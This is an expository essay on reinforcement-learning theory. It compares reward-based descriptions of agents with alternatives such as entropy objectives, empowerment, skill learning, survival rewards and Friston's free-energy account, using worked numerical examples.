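A reward description can be useful because it compresses the behaviour. On a grid of 100 cells with 100 energy levels, Rπ is a list of 10,000 actions, as long as the policy. The reward "1 per step alive" takes one line once the observer has the map. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They moved an object around a small grid with four coloured balloons and compared two kinds of description. A "device" chooses its move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. They gave the two kinds equal prior probability, divided each half among the possible devices or goals, and updated on the object's moves using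 Bayes' rule.

When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent description when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reaction to the surroundings was even less likely to produce that route. Neither description fit 100 random moves well, but the device description had a probability of 92%.

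These verdicts depend on which descriptions the observer considers. One path led first towards the magenta balloon and then towards the green one. The device description fitted better if the agent could have only one goal, but the agent description fitted much better once the goal could change. If the observer also allowed a reward such as Rπ for every possible device, even the circling object could be classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues recognise that, in a more general version of their method, everything may look like an agent if any device can be redescribed as one. They propose making a reward less probable the longer its description is, and doubling that penalty if necessary. Rπ has to contain the device's whole rule, so a large enough penalty for length removes its advantage over describing the behaviour directly.

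Another standard is whether the reward predicts behaviour in new situations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a succinct form of an agent's preferences that can transfer to other agents, and that is still a useful starting point when the new agent's world has additional states. If the food moves from one corner to another, a reward for meals predicts that the animal will change its route once it has found the food. Rπ predicts the old route, and has no entries for cells the observer has never seen. This standard is demanding only if the observer keeps the reward fixed, because an observer who may write a new reward after each change can again fit anything.

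A reward description can meet both of these standards without matching any mechanism inside the agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without any search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Finding out whether a creature contains a reward signal requires evidence from inside it.

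Proponents of the rival accounts must meet the same standards, but many also make the stronger claim that their objective is not equivalent to a fixed reward. One can test this claim by checking whether the objective depends on the agent's policy, the world's dynamics or the agent's beliefs.

### Dependence on the policy

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, write the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning as

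J = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)

where d(s,a) is the policy's visit frequency for action a in state s, scaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. The rewards are fixed weights, so J is linear in the visit frequencies.

Take again the world with one state and two actions, and let p be the probability of L. The visit frequencies are p and 1 − p, so

J = p r(L) + (1 − p) r(R) = r(R) + p[r(L) − r(R)]

As p varies, this is a straight line. If the rewards differ, the best policy is at an extreme, p = 0 or p = 1. If they are equal, every p is equally good. The entropy of the choice is

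H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The slope of entropy is ln[(1 − p)/p], which is positive below p = ½ and negative above it, so entropy has a single maximum at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, about 0.69. No fixed reward makes p = ½ the only optimum. Zahavy and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that some objectives match no fixed reward, because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but no deterministic policy maximises entropy.

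Adding memory solves only half the problem. An agent that remembers its last action and gets a reward of 1 for switching will alternate between L and R, so in the long run it takes each action half the time. This matches the even split in visit frequencies, but an observer who knows the last action can predict the next with certainty, so the action entropy in each state is zero. The alternating agent therefore fails completely under an account such as the maximum occupancy principle, which is about unpredictable action.

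A defender of reward can also redescribe the actions. If the agent's action is to choose the number p, and some mechanism then tosses a coin with that bias, H is an ordinary fixed reward for choosing p. The result of the test therefore depends on how we describe the agent's actions. The redescription is legitimate, but it replaces two actions with a continuous range of them and makes the agent's randomness part of the environment.

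### Recovering entropy with a changing reward

The work of Zahavy and colleagues came after *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), in which Hazan, Kakade and colleagues asked what an agent could usefully learn without a reward signal. One answer was a policy that visits all states as evenly as possible, maximising the entropy of its state visits. Their method still uses rewards at every stage. It estimates how often the agent's current mixture of policies visits each state, then sets each state's reward to the slope of the objective with respect to that state's visit frequency, so that rarely visited states get higher rewards. An ordinary planner finds a good policy for that reward. The method adds this policy to the mixture with a small weight and starts again. To use the mixture, the agent draws one of the policies at random and follows it throughout.

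In the two-action world, suppose the mixture chooses L 90% of the time. Leaving out a constant, the reward for each action is minus the logarithm of its frequency, which gives 0.11 for L and 2.30 for R, so the best policy always chooses R. If the method adds that policy with a weight of 10%, the share of L falls to 81%, and the rewards become 0.21 and 1.66. After six rounds, L has a share of about 48% and the higher reward, so the next policy always chooses L. From then on, the share stays within about three percentage points of one half, and a smaller weight brings it closer. Every policy in the mixture is deterministic, so only the mixture as a whole splits its choices evenly.

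Hazan and colleagues prove that their method can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. For smooth objectives, the number of rounds it needs does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth at zero, so they optimise a smoothed version, and their bound for entropy grows with the number of states.

Zahavy and colleagues extend the idea to minimising any convex function of the visit frequencies. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Minus the entropy is an example.) They treat the problem as a game in which a "cost player" sets the rewards in response to what the agent has done so far, and a "policy player" learns to maximise them with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average of the policies approaches the solution, and for suitable players the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. The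 same game covers imitating an expert's visit frequencies. It also covers maximising one reward while limiting the average of another, which is the kind of goal that violates the independence axiom.

The agent cannot learn the behaviour from the final reward alone. In the two-action world, L and R give the same reward once their shares are equal, so an agent that received only this final reward would be indifferent between all policies. The guarantee of convergence also requires convexity. DIAYN, a method for learning skills that lead to different states, maximises a function that it would have to minimise for the proof to apply, although Zahavy and colleagues derive its changing reward in the same way.

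These results support much of what the defender of reward claims. A creature that can already learn from reward needs no second learning mechanism to pursue entropy, provided that something inside it keeps adjusting the reward. An experimenter who recorded the signal would find a single number at each step, as reinforcement learning describes. But the rival theorist can point out that this number depends on the creature's past behaviour, which makes it an intrinsic reward. We have to mention entropy to explain why the reward for L fell after the creature had chosen L many times. The title of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues is therefore true of the learning algorithm, but their proof shows that a fixed reward is not enough.

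### Dependence on the world's dynamics

Some objectives depend on what the agent could do in its surroundings. Suppose an animal prefers cells that give it many places to go, and scores each cell by the logarithm of the number of cells it can occupy after one step. An open cell scores ln 9, about 2.20, and a cell in a narrow corridor scores ln 3, about 1.10. In this one world, a fixed reward equal to these scores reproduces the animal's behaviour exactly. The scores do not depend on the policy, so the objective is linear in the visit frequencies and the two-action argument doesn't apply.

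If the corridor's walls collapse, the same rule gives its cells a score of 2.20, while the old list still gives them 1.10. An observer can write a new list, but only by using the rule about reachable cells. Empowerment also depends on the dynamics in this way.

An animal's behaviour can change when the world changes even if its objective stays the same. A food-seeking animal will also use the corridor more if the collapse opens a shorter way to food, because the value function depends on the transition probabilities even when the reward does not. A fair experiment has to change how many cells the animal can reach without changing its access to food and safety. An animal with a fixed reward for food and safety should then have no new reason to go to the corridor, whereas one that likes having many places to go should start visiting it as soon as it knows that the walls are gone.

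### Dependence on beliefs

An agent may also value what it learns. Suppose food is equally likely to be to the left or right of a lookout point, and one look reveals which side it is on. An animal that values a look by the uncertainty it removes gives the first look a value of ln 2, about 0.69, and the second a value of 0. The animal may be in the same cell with the same energy both times, so a fixed reward that depends only on cell, energy level and action cannot produce both values.

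Including the food's true location in the state does not help. The expected reward for looking would then be the average of the rewards for looking in the two cases, weighted by the animal's belief. An animal that is sure the food is on the left, or sure it is on the right, gains no information by looking, so the reward must be zero in both cases. The expected reward at even odds would then also be zero, but the score there should be 0.69.

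The score becomes a fixed reward only if the state includes the belief itself. If b is the probability that the animal gives to the left side, the reward for a look is

R(b, look) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

which is 0.69 at even odds, 0.33 when the animal is 90% sure, and 0 when it is certain. A defender of reward can reasonably adopt this description, since theorists already treat beliefs as states when an agent cannot observe its whole situation. In the usual treatment, however, the reward still comes from the hidden state, through the weighted average that fails here. With a reward on beliefs, two animals with the same energy in the same cell, with the food in the same place, can get different rewards for the same look because one of them knows more.

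Looking for information also doesn't show that an animal values it for its own sake. A look raises the chance of choosing the correct side from one half to certainty, so it is worth half a meal to an animal that cares only about food. When the answer can no longer affect what the animal eats, that animal has no reason to look, but one that values removing uncertainty still scores 0.69 for its first look. Active inference gives an agent the same reason to look, because it ranks actions partly by how much uncertainty they are expected to remove.

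## Empowerment as control over future observations

An animal that prefers cells with many ways out is following a simple version of empowerment, an objective that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it lets them do more. Evolution could hardly prepare animals for every situation separately, so Salge and colleagues suggest that it gave them a general preference for situations where they have a lot of influence. They limit this hypothesis to animals with no more specific goal at the time.

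The formal definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of n actions, and an observation comes out at the end. The empowerment of a state s is the channel's capacity, which is the largest possible mutual information between the two:

Cₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences, including ones the agent would never use. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore uses the maximising distribution to score the state, not to model behaviour. Most work assumes that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, but *Goal Revelation* uses a closed-loop version, in which later actions can depend on what the agent has already observed.

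Suppose an animal on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay still, and walls block its moves. Without noise, each action has a single result, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the next cell. That entropy is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the animal can bring about. Away from the walls, this is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a corner, two of the moves fail, so empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A dead animal can only remain in its current cell, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

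Empowerment is also zero in a room where the animal lands on a random neighbouring cell whatever it does. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, but this animal is alive and has only lost control over where it goes.

With longer action sequences, empowerment depends on more of the surroundings. In an open field, the animal can reach 13 cells in two steps. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment in a maze of 100 cells and found values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although five steps cover only part of it.

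Empowerment also depends on what the agent can observe. In another simulation, a box stood in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent could see it.

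### Finding the capacity of a noisy channel

With noise, counting outcomes is no longer enough. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts by making all action sequences equally likely. It then scores each sequence a by how far its outcomes depart from the average over all sequences:

d(a) = D( p(o|a) ‖ p(o) )

A sequence a with distinctive outcomes gets a high score d(a) because it is useful for sending information. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. The average of d(a) approaches the empowerment.

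Suppose one action always takes the animal left, another always right, and a jump lands it left or right at random. If the three actions are equally likely, the average outcome is half left and half right, so the two reliable actions score 1 bit each, the jump scores 0, and the average score is 0.67 bits. After one update, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the average is 0.8. After another, the average is 0.89. With further updates, the jump's probability keeps shrinking and the average approaches 1 bit, because the jump gives the animal no control over where it lands and the other two actions do.

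### Balancing a pole

Salge and colleagues list pole balancing among the problems that have been solved using empowerment. A small model shows how an agent can balance a pole without a reward for doing so. Suppose the pole's lean is measured in whole units. At each step, a leaning pole falls one unit further in the same direction, and the agent can push it by up to two units either way. At three units, the pole hits the floor and stays there.

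From upright, the agent can produce five different positions. At a lean of one unit it can produce four, since a push of either strength in the direction of the lean ends on the floor. At two units it can produce three, and on the floor only one. One-step empowerment is therefore 2.32, 2.00, 1.58 and 0 bits, respectively. An agent that always moves to the reachable position with the highest empowerment will bring a leaning pole upright, because it has fewer options when the pole leans.

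Once the pole is upright, the agent stops pushing. Its empowerment counts five possible positions, but the agent produces only one of them, because the other four score lower. This is why empowerment-maximising agents tend to stay near states of high control. In simulations from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), such an agent settled near one food source and explored little beyond it.

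### Whether empowerment is a reward

Empowerment does not depend on the agent's policy, because its definition takes the maximum over all ways of acting. In a single known world, it is therefore a fixed function of the state, like the score for reachable cells. A designer could give an ordinary learner a reward of 2.32 for an upright pole, 2.00 for a lean of one unit, and so on, and the learner would balance the pole just as well.

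An agent that maximises empowerment behaves differently from this learner when the dynamics change, which shows that empowerment is an intrinsic reward. Suppose someone installs a bracket that locks the pole whenever it is upright. Empowerment in the upright position falls to zero, while a lean of one unit still allows four outcomes. If both agents know about the bracket, the learner, which still has the old rewards, will push the pole into it and collect 2.32 at every step. The empowerment-maximising agent will hold the pole at a lean of one unit, pushing it back by one at each step.

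### Horizon, cost and addition over time

The designer chooses the horizon n, and a bad choice can make empowerment useless. With a one-step horizon, the centre of a room three cells wide scores the same as an open field. With a horizon long enough to reach any of 100 cells from any other, every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so empowerment gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The same thing happens if the agent's sensors record every action it takes, because every action sequence then has a distinguishable result.

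Over a short horizon, a starving animal can have the same empowerment as a well-fed one. In the grid that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use, an animal with one unit of energy left can still move once before it dies. Away from food and walls, its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as a well-fed animal's, because dying in five different cells counts as five outcomes. Over two steps, the starving animal has lower empowerment because it can still reach only five cells, while the well-fed one can reach 13.

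Longer horizons require much more computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences but almost 9.8 million ten-step sequences, and the agent has to evaluate them separately for every state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stop at five steps for this reason. Researchers have found several shortcuts. One keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where they end. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) instead estimates empowerment from a sparse sample of sequences.

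When movement is continuous, an agent that could choose its force with unlimited precision and measure the result perfectly would have infinite empowerment, so the designer has to assume some noise and a limit on power. If the effect of the action is approximately linear and the noise is Gaussian, empowerment can be calculated quickly. In one dimension, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the variance that the action can produce and N is the variance of the noise, so P = 15N gives 2 bits. The result therefore depends on a noise level and a power limit that the designer may have chosen for convenience.

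Salge and colleagues propose only that animals behave as if they maximised empowerment, or use some approximation to it. Their proposal therefore avoids a serious objection to the claim that animals calculate their empowerment, which is that the computation would be too demanding. But the proposal does not specify a mechanism, so it gives no reason to expect an animal's brain to contain an empowerment signal in place of a reward signal.

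Empowerment over several steps is also not the sum of one-step empowerments. In an open field, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, but two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits instead of 4.64, because many pairs of moves end in the same cell. No Bellman equation builds long-horizon empowerment out of one-step empowerment, which makes it harder to calculate, but an agent can still add up the empowerment values of the states it visits. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) combines external reward and empowerment in one Bellman principle, so an agent can pursue both together.

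### Cheese, shocks and a cue

A more basic objection is that empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, regardless of what those outcomes are. A maze from Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrates this. One arm ends in cheese and the other in a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Both arms are traps. Once the agent enters one, it keeps getting the cheese or the shock whatever it does next.

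At the start, going left and going right each bring cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as the same action. Visiting the cue leads to different observations, so the agent has two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. After it sees the cue, each of its three actions has a different and predictable result, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but empowerment is zero in either trap.

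Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploration increases empowerment. This holds for what they call subjective empowerment, which they calculate from the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions. Seeing the cue changes only the agent's knowledge, while the walls, the cheese and the shock stay the same. Subjective empowerment can therefore be a fixed reward only if the state includes the agent's beliefs, just as with an animal that values information.

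But an agent that maximised empowerment would stay at the cue forever, because eating the cheese would reduce its empowerment to zero, as the shock would. The agent in the paper goes on to the cheese because Wilson and colleagues gave it a preference for cheese and an aversion to shocks. They use empowerment only to measure the agent's control. They also distinguish this potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which accounts for how preferences narrow what the agent will do. An agent that likes cheese will always visit the cue and then eat, so its actual empowerment is always zero.

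A defender can reply that real food does not trap the animal that eats it, and that starvation would soon remove all the animal's options. This is true of food in many environments, and it explains why empowerment can be a good stand-in for fitness. But the reply doesn't cover cases where something valuable requires giving up control, as when a parent stays with its young. Salge and colleagues accept that an empowerment-maximising agent will not seek out a goal state that doesn't have high empowerment.

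One remedy is to count only some observations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a sensor that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. Wilson and colleagues propose calculating empowerment only over the kinds of observation about which the agent has preferences. They found this useful because in a standard software version of their maze the agent also observes its position, so each action has distinguishable results from the start and the cue cannot increase empowerment. Choosing the sensor is a weaker intervention than writing a reward, since an agent that senses only cheese and shocks is still indifferent between them. But it brings back a judgement about what matters, which defining empowerment was meant to avoid.

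### From action sequences to skills

Instead of asking which action sequences have distinguishable results, one can ask the same of whole policies. DIAYN, the skill-learning method whose objective fell outside the convergence proof for convex problems, does this. The agent draws a label z at random and follows the policy, or skill, that belongs to that label. A predictor tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The skill gets the reward

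r(s,z) = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label and p is the probability of drawing it. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. DIAYN also encourages varied actions within each skill. Unlike empowerment, it keeps the distribution over labels fixed, usually an even one, instead of searching for the one that carries the most information.

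Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, and each takes it to a different corner of a room. Once the agent reaches a corner, the predictor assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits. If two skills lead to the same corner, the predictor can assign each only a probability of ½ there, so the reward is 1 bit. The reward increases if the two skills lead to different corners instead.

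The reward for standing in a given corner therefore depends on where the agent's other skills go. Because the reward depends on the policy, no fixed reward for states and actions can replace it, even in a single known world. Skill learning also makes the agent's behavior more varied, since the agent runs all its skills in turn, whereas the pole balancer never uses most of its options. But DIAYN's reward, like empowerment, ignores whether outcomes are good or bad for the agent. A skill that leaves the agent starving in an empty corner gets the same reward as one that leads it to food in another, as long as the predictor can tell the two skills apart.

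### Ringstrom's self-preserving agent

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) uses empowerment to choose between goals. He presents his Self-Preserving Agent as proof that a flexible agent can keep itself alive without receiving a reward signal or maximising reward. The agent's bodily variables change over time, and it gets stuck in an absorbing state if it fails to carry out the policies that regulate them.

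Methods that use several rewards represent each objective as a sum. Ringstrom instead represents objectives as state-spaces, each of which can change by its own rules. His example is a video game in which a character can carry at most 999 coins. A player with 900 coins who finds 200 and then spends 150 ends with 849. If the player spends the 150 first, the final balance is 950. Summing the gains and losses gives 950 in both cases.

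This counts against summing coins as if there were no limit, but not against reward in general. If the state includes the current balance, the cap is part of the transition rules, and the designer can reward the agent for each actual change in the balance. Finding 200 coins with 900 in the wallet then gives a reward of 99, and the rewards add up correctly in any order. Another option is to change how rewards combine. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) generalises the Bellman equation to operations other than addition. For a wallet that starts empty and only fills, the operation could add each new reward to the total of later rewards and cap the result at 999.

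Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, have a better argument, which is about planning. They describe a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key that opens a mountain door, and drink often enough to stay alive. A reward function on the combination of all these variables is hard to write, and its value function may become useless when a goal or a rule changes. They therefore replace the reward with a goal function g(x,a), the probability that an action achieves the goal, and a constraint function c(x,a), the probability that it breaks no constraint. The highest achievable probability of success, κ, satisfies

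κ(x) = maxₐ { g(x,a)c(x,a) + [1 − g(x,a)]c(x,a)E[κ(x′)] }

Suppose the badger can reach a lake in two steps, each with a 10% chance of meeting a predator, or take a safe detour of four steps. The direct route has κ = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the detour has κ = 1, so the badger takes the detour.

Ringstrom and Schrater call this a reward-free decision process, but the equation for κ has the same form as the Bellman equation with reward gc and discount factor (1 − g)c. Neither quantity depends on the policy or the transition probabilities, so gc counts as an extrinsic reward. The axioms behind the reward hypothesis also allow the discount to vary from step to step. The badger would behave the same way if it received a reward of 1 for reaching the lake safely and discounted the future by the risk at each step.

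Their method keeps information that an ordinary value function discards. For every policy, it records the probability of success or failure at each place and time. A planner can use these records to join policies or to check how likely a plan is to break a constraint. When several actions have the same chance of success, the method selects the fastest. These advantages give an agent with many changing goals reason to store more than a single value, but they do not show that its goals cannot be expressed as rewards.

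### Empowerment gain and expected utility

Ringstrom's agent chooses its goals using the valence function, which measures the change in empowerment from following a policy. Suppose the badger can bring about four goal states before it finds the key and eight afterwards. Fetching the key then has a valence of log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit. Dying would reduce four possible states to one, a loss of 2 bits. The agent therefore has reason both to fetch the key and to stay alive, without a separate reward for either.

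Over a series of policies, these changes add up to the final empowerment minus the initial empowerment. The same construction turns any utility function into a reward, by rewarding the agent for each rise in utility. Valence is therefore an intrinsic reward, since it depends on the world's dynamics and the agent maximises it. Ringstrom even uses the word "maximization" in the title of *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*. His agent does without a fixed external reward, which is a narrower claim than the title of his 2022 paper suggests.

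That paper does not refute the idea from AI safety that expected-utility maximisation is the limit of agency, though one reader thought it did. An agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected gain in empowerment is maximising expected utility, where the utility is the empowerment of the state it ends up in. A counterexample would need preferences that break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

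Subjective empowerment comes closer to providing a counterexample to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. An agent that knows where the cheese is has 1.58 bits of empowerment in either version of the maze. If a coin toss decides between the versions and the agent doesn't see the result, it has only 1 bit. Independence would require a coin toss between two equally good situations to be as good as either. A defender of expected utility can answer that knowing and not knowing are different outcomes, and give them different utilities. This works, but it means describing the agent's situation partly by what the agent believes.

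### Survival as a reward

Self-preservation on its own is easier to turn into a reward. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts with an agent that receives no reward and tries to maximise the probability of staying alive for T steps. He shows that standard reinforcement learning can work towards this goal with the reward

r(s) = ln P(alive at the next step | s)

The logarithm turns a product of survival probabilities into a sum. In Yoshida's test, an agent in a grid of nine cells had to keep its battery charged and avoid a harmful object. The reward was 0 at a battery level of 60 and −0.9 at a level of 30, and it was 0.69 lower if the agent had eaten the harmful object. The agent learned to survive. The reward is extrinsic because the battery level is part of the state.

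But the conversion is not exact, because the expected sum of these rewards is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. Suppose one plan gives a 50% chance of survival, while another leads with equal probability to a place with a 90% chance or one with a 20% chance. The second plan gives a better overall chance of survival, 55%. But its expected log probability is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first, so an agent with Yoshida's reward would choose the first.

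The goal of staying alive can be expressed exactly as a reward if the state is expanded to record the time and whether the agent is alive. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for being alive at step T and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected reward equal to the probability of survival. This goal therefore does not require an alternative to reward.

An agent that maximises empowerment seeks more than survival. Suppose an animal lives in a cage of nine cells with unlimited food, and someone opens the door onto an equally safe field. A reward for survival gives it no reason to leave. With a two-step horizon, its empowerment is 3.17 bits in the middle of the cage and 3.70 bits in the open field, so an animal that maximises empowerment will leave if it can see that far ahead.

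## Free energy and action as fulfilled expectation

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed the free-energy account. Unlike empowerment, it begins with the particular states a creature must stay in to survive. On this account, an animal eats because it expects to be well fed and acts to make that expectation come true. Proponents call this active inference.

### From staying alive to low surprise

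A living thing occupies only a small part of the states it could be in. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) builds the account on this fact. The share of time an animal spends in a state s, measured over a long enough period, gives the probability p(s). The surprise of a state is −ln p(s), and the long-run average of surprise is the entropy of the animal's states. Suppose an animal's temperature is normal 98% of the time, too low 1% of the time and too high 1% of the time. The normal state has a surprise of 0.02 and the other two have 4.61 each, so the average surprise is 0.11. An object that spent a third of its time in each of these three states would average 1.10.

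Low entropy alone does not distinguish the living from the dead, because a corpse that stays cold forever has an entropy of zero. Friston and Ao therefore use the probabilities that apply to the kind of creature in question. The corpse has a surprise of 4.61 at every moment under the living animal's probabilities.

This definition makes it almost a tautology that surviving animals have low average surprise. The substantive hypothesis is that animals perceive and act to reduce surprise. This needs a further assumption, because an animal has access only to its sensory input, which it could make more predictable by shutting its eyes. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, assume that natural selection has given animals senses that track the states that matter, and that animals use them.

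### The bound on surprise

The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is a sum over all the ways in which o could have come about. If there are 30 possible causes, each present or absent, the sum has about a billion terms. The agent avoids this sum by keeping a belief q(x) about the hidden causes x and reducing the variational free energy:

F = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(o,x)]

where p(o,x) is the probability that the agent's model gives to the causes and the observation together. The agent already has both quantities, and if q has a simple form, the sum breaks into manageable parts. Since p(o,x) = p(x|o)p(o),

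F = D( q(x) ‖ p(x|o) ) − ln p(o)

A KL divergence is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. F equals the surprise when q is the posterior, the correct probability of each cause given the observation.

Suppose an animal in its burrow hears a rustle. Before the sound, its model put the probability of wind outside at 90% and of a predator at 10%. Wind causes a rustle 20% of the time and a predator 80% of the time, so the probability of a rustle is 0.26 and its surprise is 1.35. If the animal goes on believing that wind is 90% likely, F is 1.47. If it raises the probability of a predator to 31%, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 1.35, and no further change of belief can lower it. But the animal can still act. If it moves to a part of the burrow where it hears nothing, its new observation has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of only 0.30.

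Perception therefore reduces free energy by changing beliefs, and action reduces it by changing the input. Which of them reduces it more depends on precision, the inverse of the variance. Suppose an animal expects a body temperature of 37°C and senses 35°C. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the sensation, the animal's belief settles at 36.8°C. The sensation is then 1.8°C below the belief, and the animal can remove this error by shivering. If the sensation is nine times as precise as the expectation, the belief settles at 35.2°C, which leaves an error of only 0.2°C for action to remove. So an animal acts on an expectation only if it holds the expectation firmly despite contrary evidence.

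### The mountain car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues claimed to solve this problem without reward, value or utility. Their car succeeded by acting to fulfill an expectation that it would move as a successful car does.

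To give it this expectation, they chose a probability distribution over positions and velocities, centred on the parking place. They added an artificial force that depended on the car's position and velocity, and adjusted it until the landscape itself would carry the car to the parking place. They put the agent in this landscape with its actions switched off. On each of 16 trials, random pushes displaced the car, and the agent sensed how the artificial force brought it back. The agent's model already had the correct mathematical form, so the agent only had to learn the parameters.

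For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the artificial force, switched off learning and switched on action. The agent still expected the car to move as it had in training, and it acted to cancel any difference between expected and sensed motion. The car backed up the opposite slope, climbed the hill and stayed there, even when a simulated wind pushed it. When the experimenters made the agent's expectations less precise, the agent acted cautiously, rocking the car until it had more momentum than it needed. With still less precision, the car kept rocking at the bottom and finally stopped resisting gravity.

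Friston and colleagues acknowledge the objection that they did the hard work themselves, since choosing the artificial force specifies an optimal policy. They reply that they had a desired state in mind but the agent did not. This is true, but the same could be said of the foraging animal that follows a list of actions left over from Q-learning. The new result from the car is that an agent can learn how its body should move without seeing any actions, then find the necessary forces itself. Behaviour cloning cannot do this, because it copies an expert's actions.

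In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) later solved the problem with much less preparation. Their agent started with a model of the landscape's mechanics, covering 1,024 combinations of position and velocity, and could choose among five levels of force. It had a prior belief that it would end up motionless at the parking place, and it inferred the actions needed to get there. The designers therefore had to specify only the destination, as they would with a reward for arriving.

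### Value as log evidence

Friston and colleagues also propose that value is evidence. In Bayesian statistics, the probability a model gives to an observation measures how strongly the observation supports the model. The logarithm of this probability is the log evidence, which is the negative of surprise. On their proposal, an observation is valuable to an agent to the extent that the agent's model predicts it, so the silence in the burrow has a value of −0.30 and the rustle −1.35.

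Friston and colleagues argue that this removes a circularity from theories of reward. In those theories, optimal behaviour maximises value, but value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. Prior beliefs, by contrast, have origins we can study. Learning shapes some of them within a lifetime, and natural selection shapes others over generations, a process they compare to a statistician choosing between models.

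The complaint is fair when an observer has inferred the reward from the behaviour. But a theorist can just as easily infer prior beliefs from behaviour, because Friston and colleagues show that suitable beliefs reproduce any optimal policy. Natural selection could also explain where a reward function came from. The proposal therefore has an advantage only if someone can identify an animal's expectations independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

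Friston and colleagues also claim that prior beliefs can specify behaviour that no value function can. Walking and writing involve movements that return to where they began. An agent that always moves to a state of higher value cannot make such movements, because every state it has left has a lower value than its current one. This argument applies to value functions that guide movement in this way, but not to reward in general. Suppose an agent on a circular track receives a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and nothing for any other action. Every position then has the same value, and the best action is always to step clockwise.

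### The dark room

Friston and colleagues report that the usual response to the theory is that animals that minimise surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. They agree that people do this when they go to bed, but add that anyone who stays in the room will eventually enter surprising states such as dehydration.

Drawing on earlier philosophical work, Sun and Firestone object in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. A person lying there could correctly expect to get hungrier and then die. To answer this objection, proponents of surprise minimisation have to explain why it would make the person leave, not just point out that a person would leave.

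In 2012, Friston, Thornton and Clark replied that surprise is always relative to an agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this reply using two entropies. The input from a dark room has zero entropy because it never changes. But if an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 5%, darkness has a surprise of 3.00 nats at every step. On this view, animals avoid dark rooms because they don't expect to be in them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in one.

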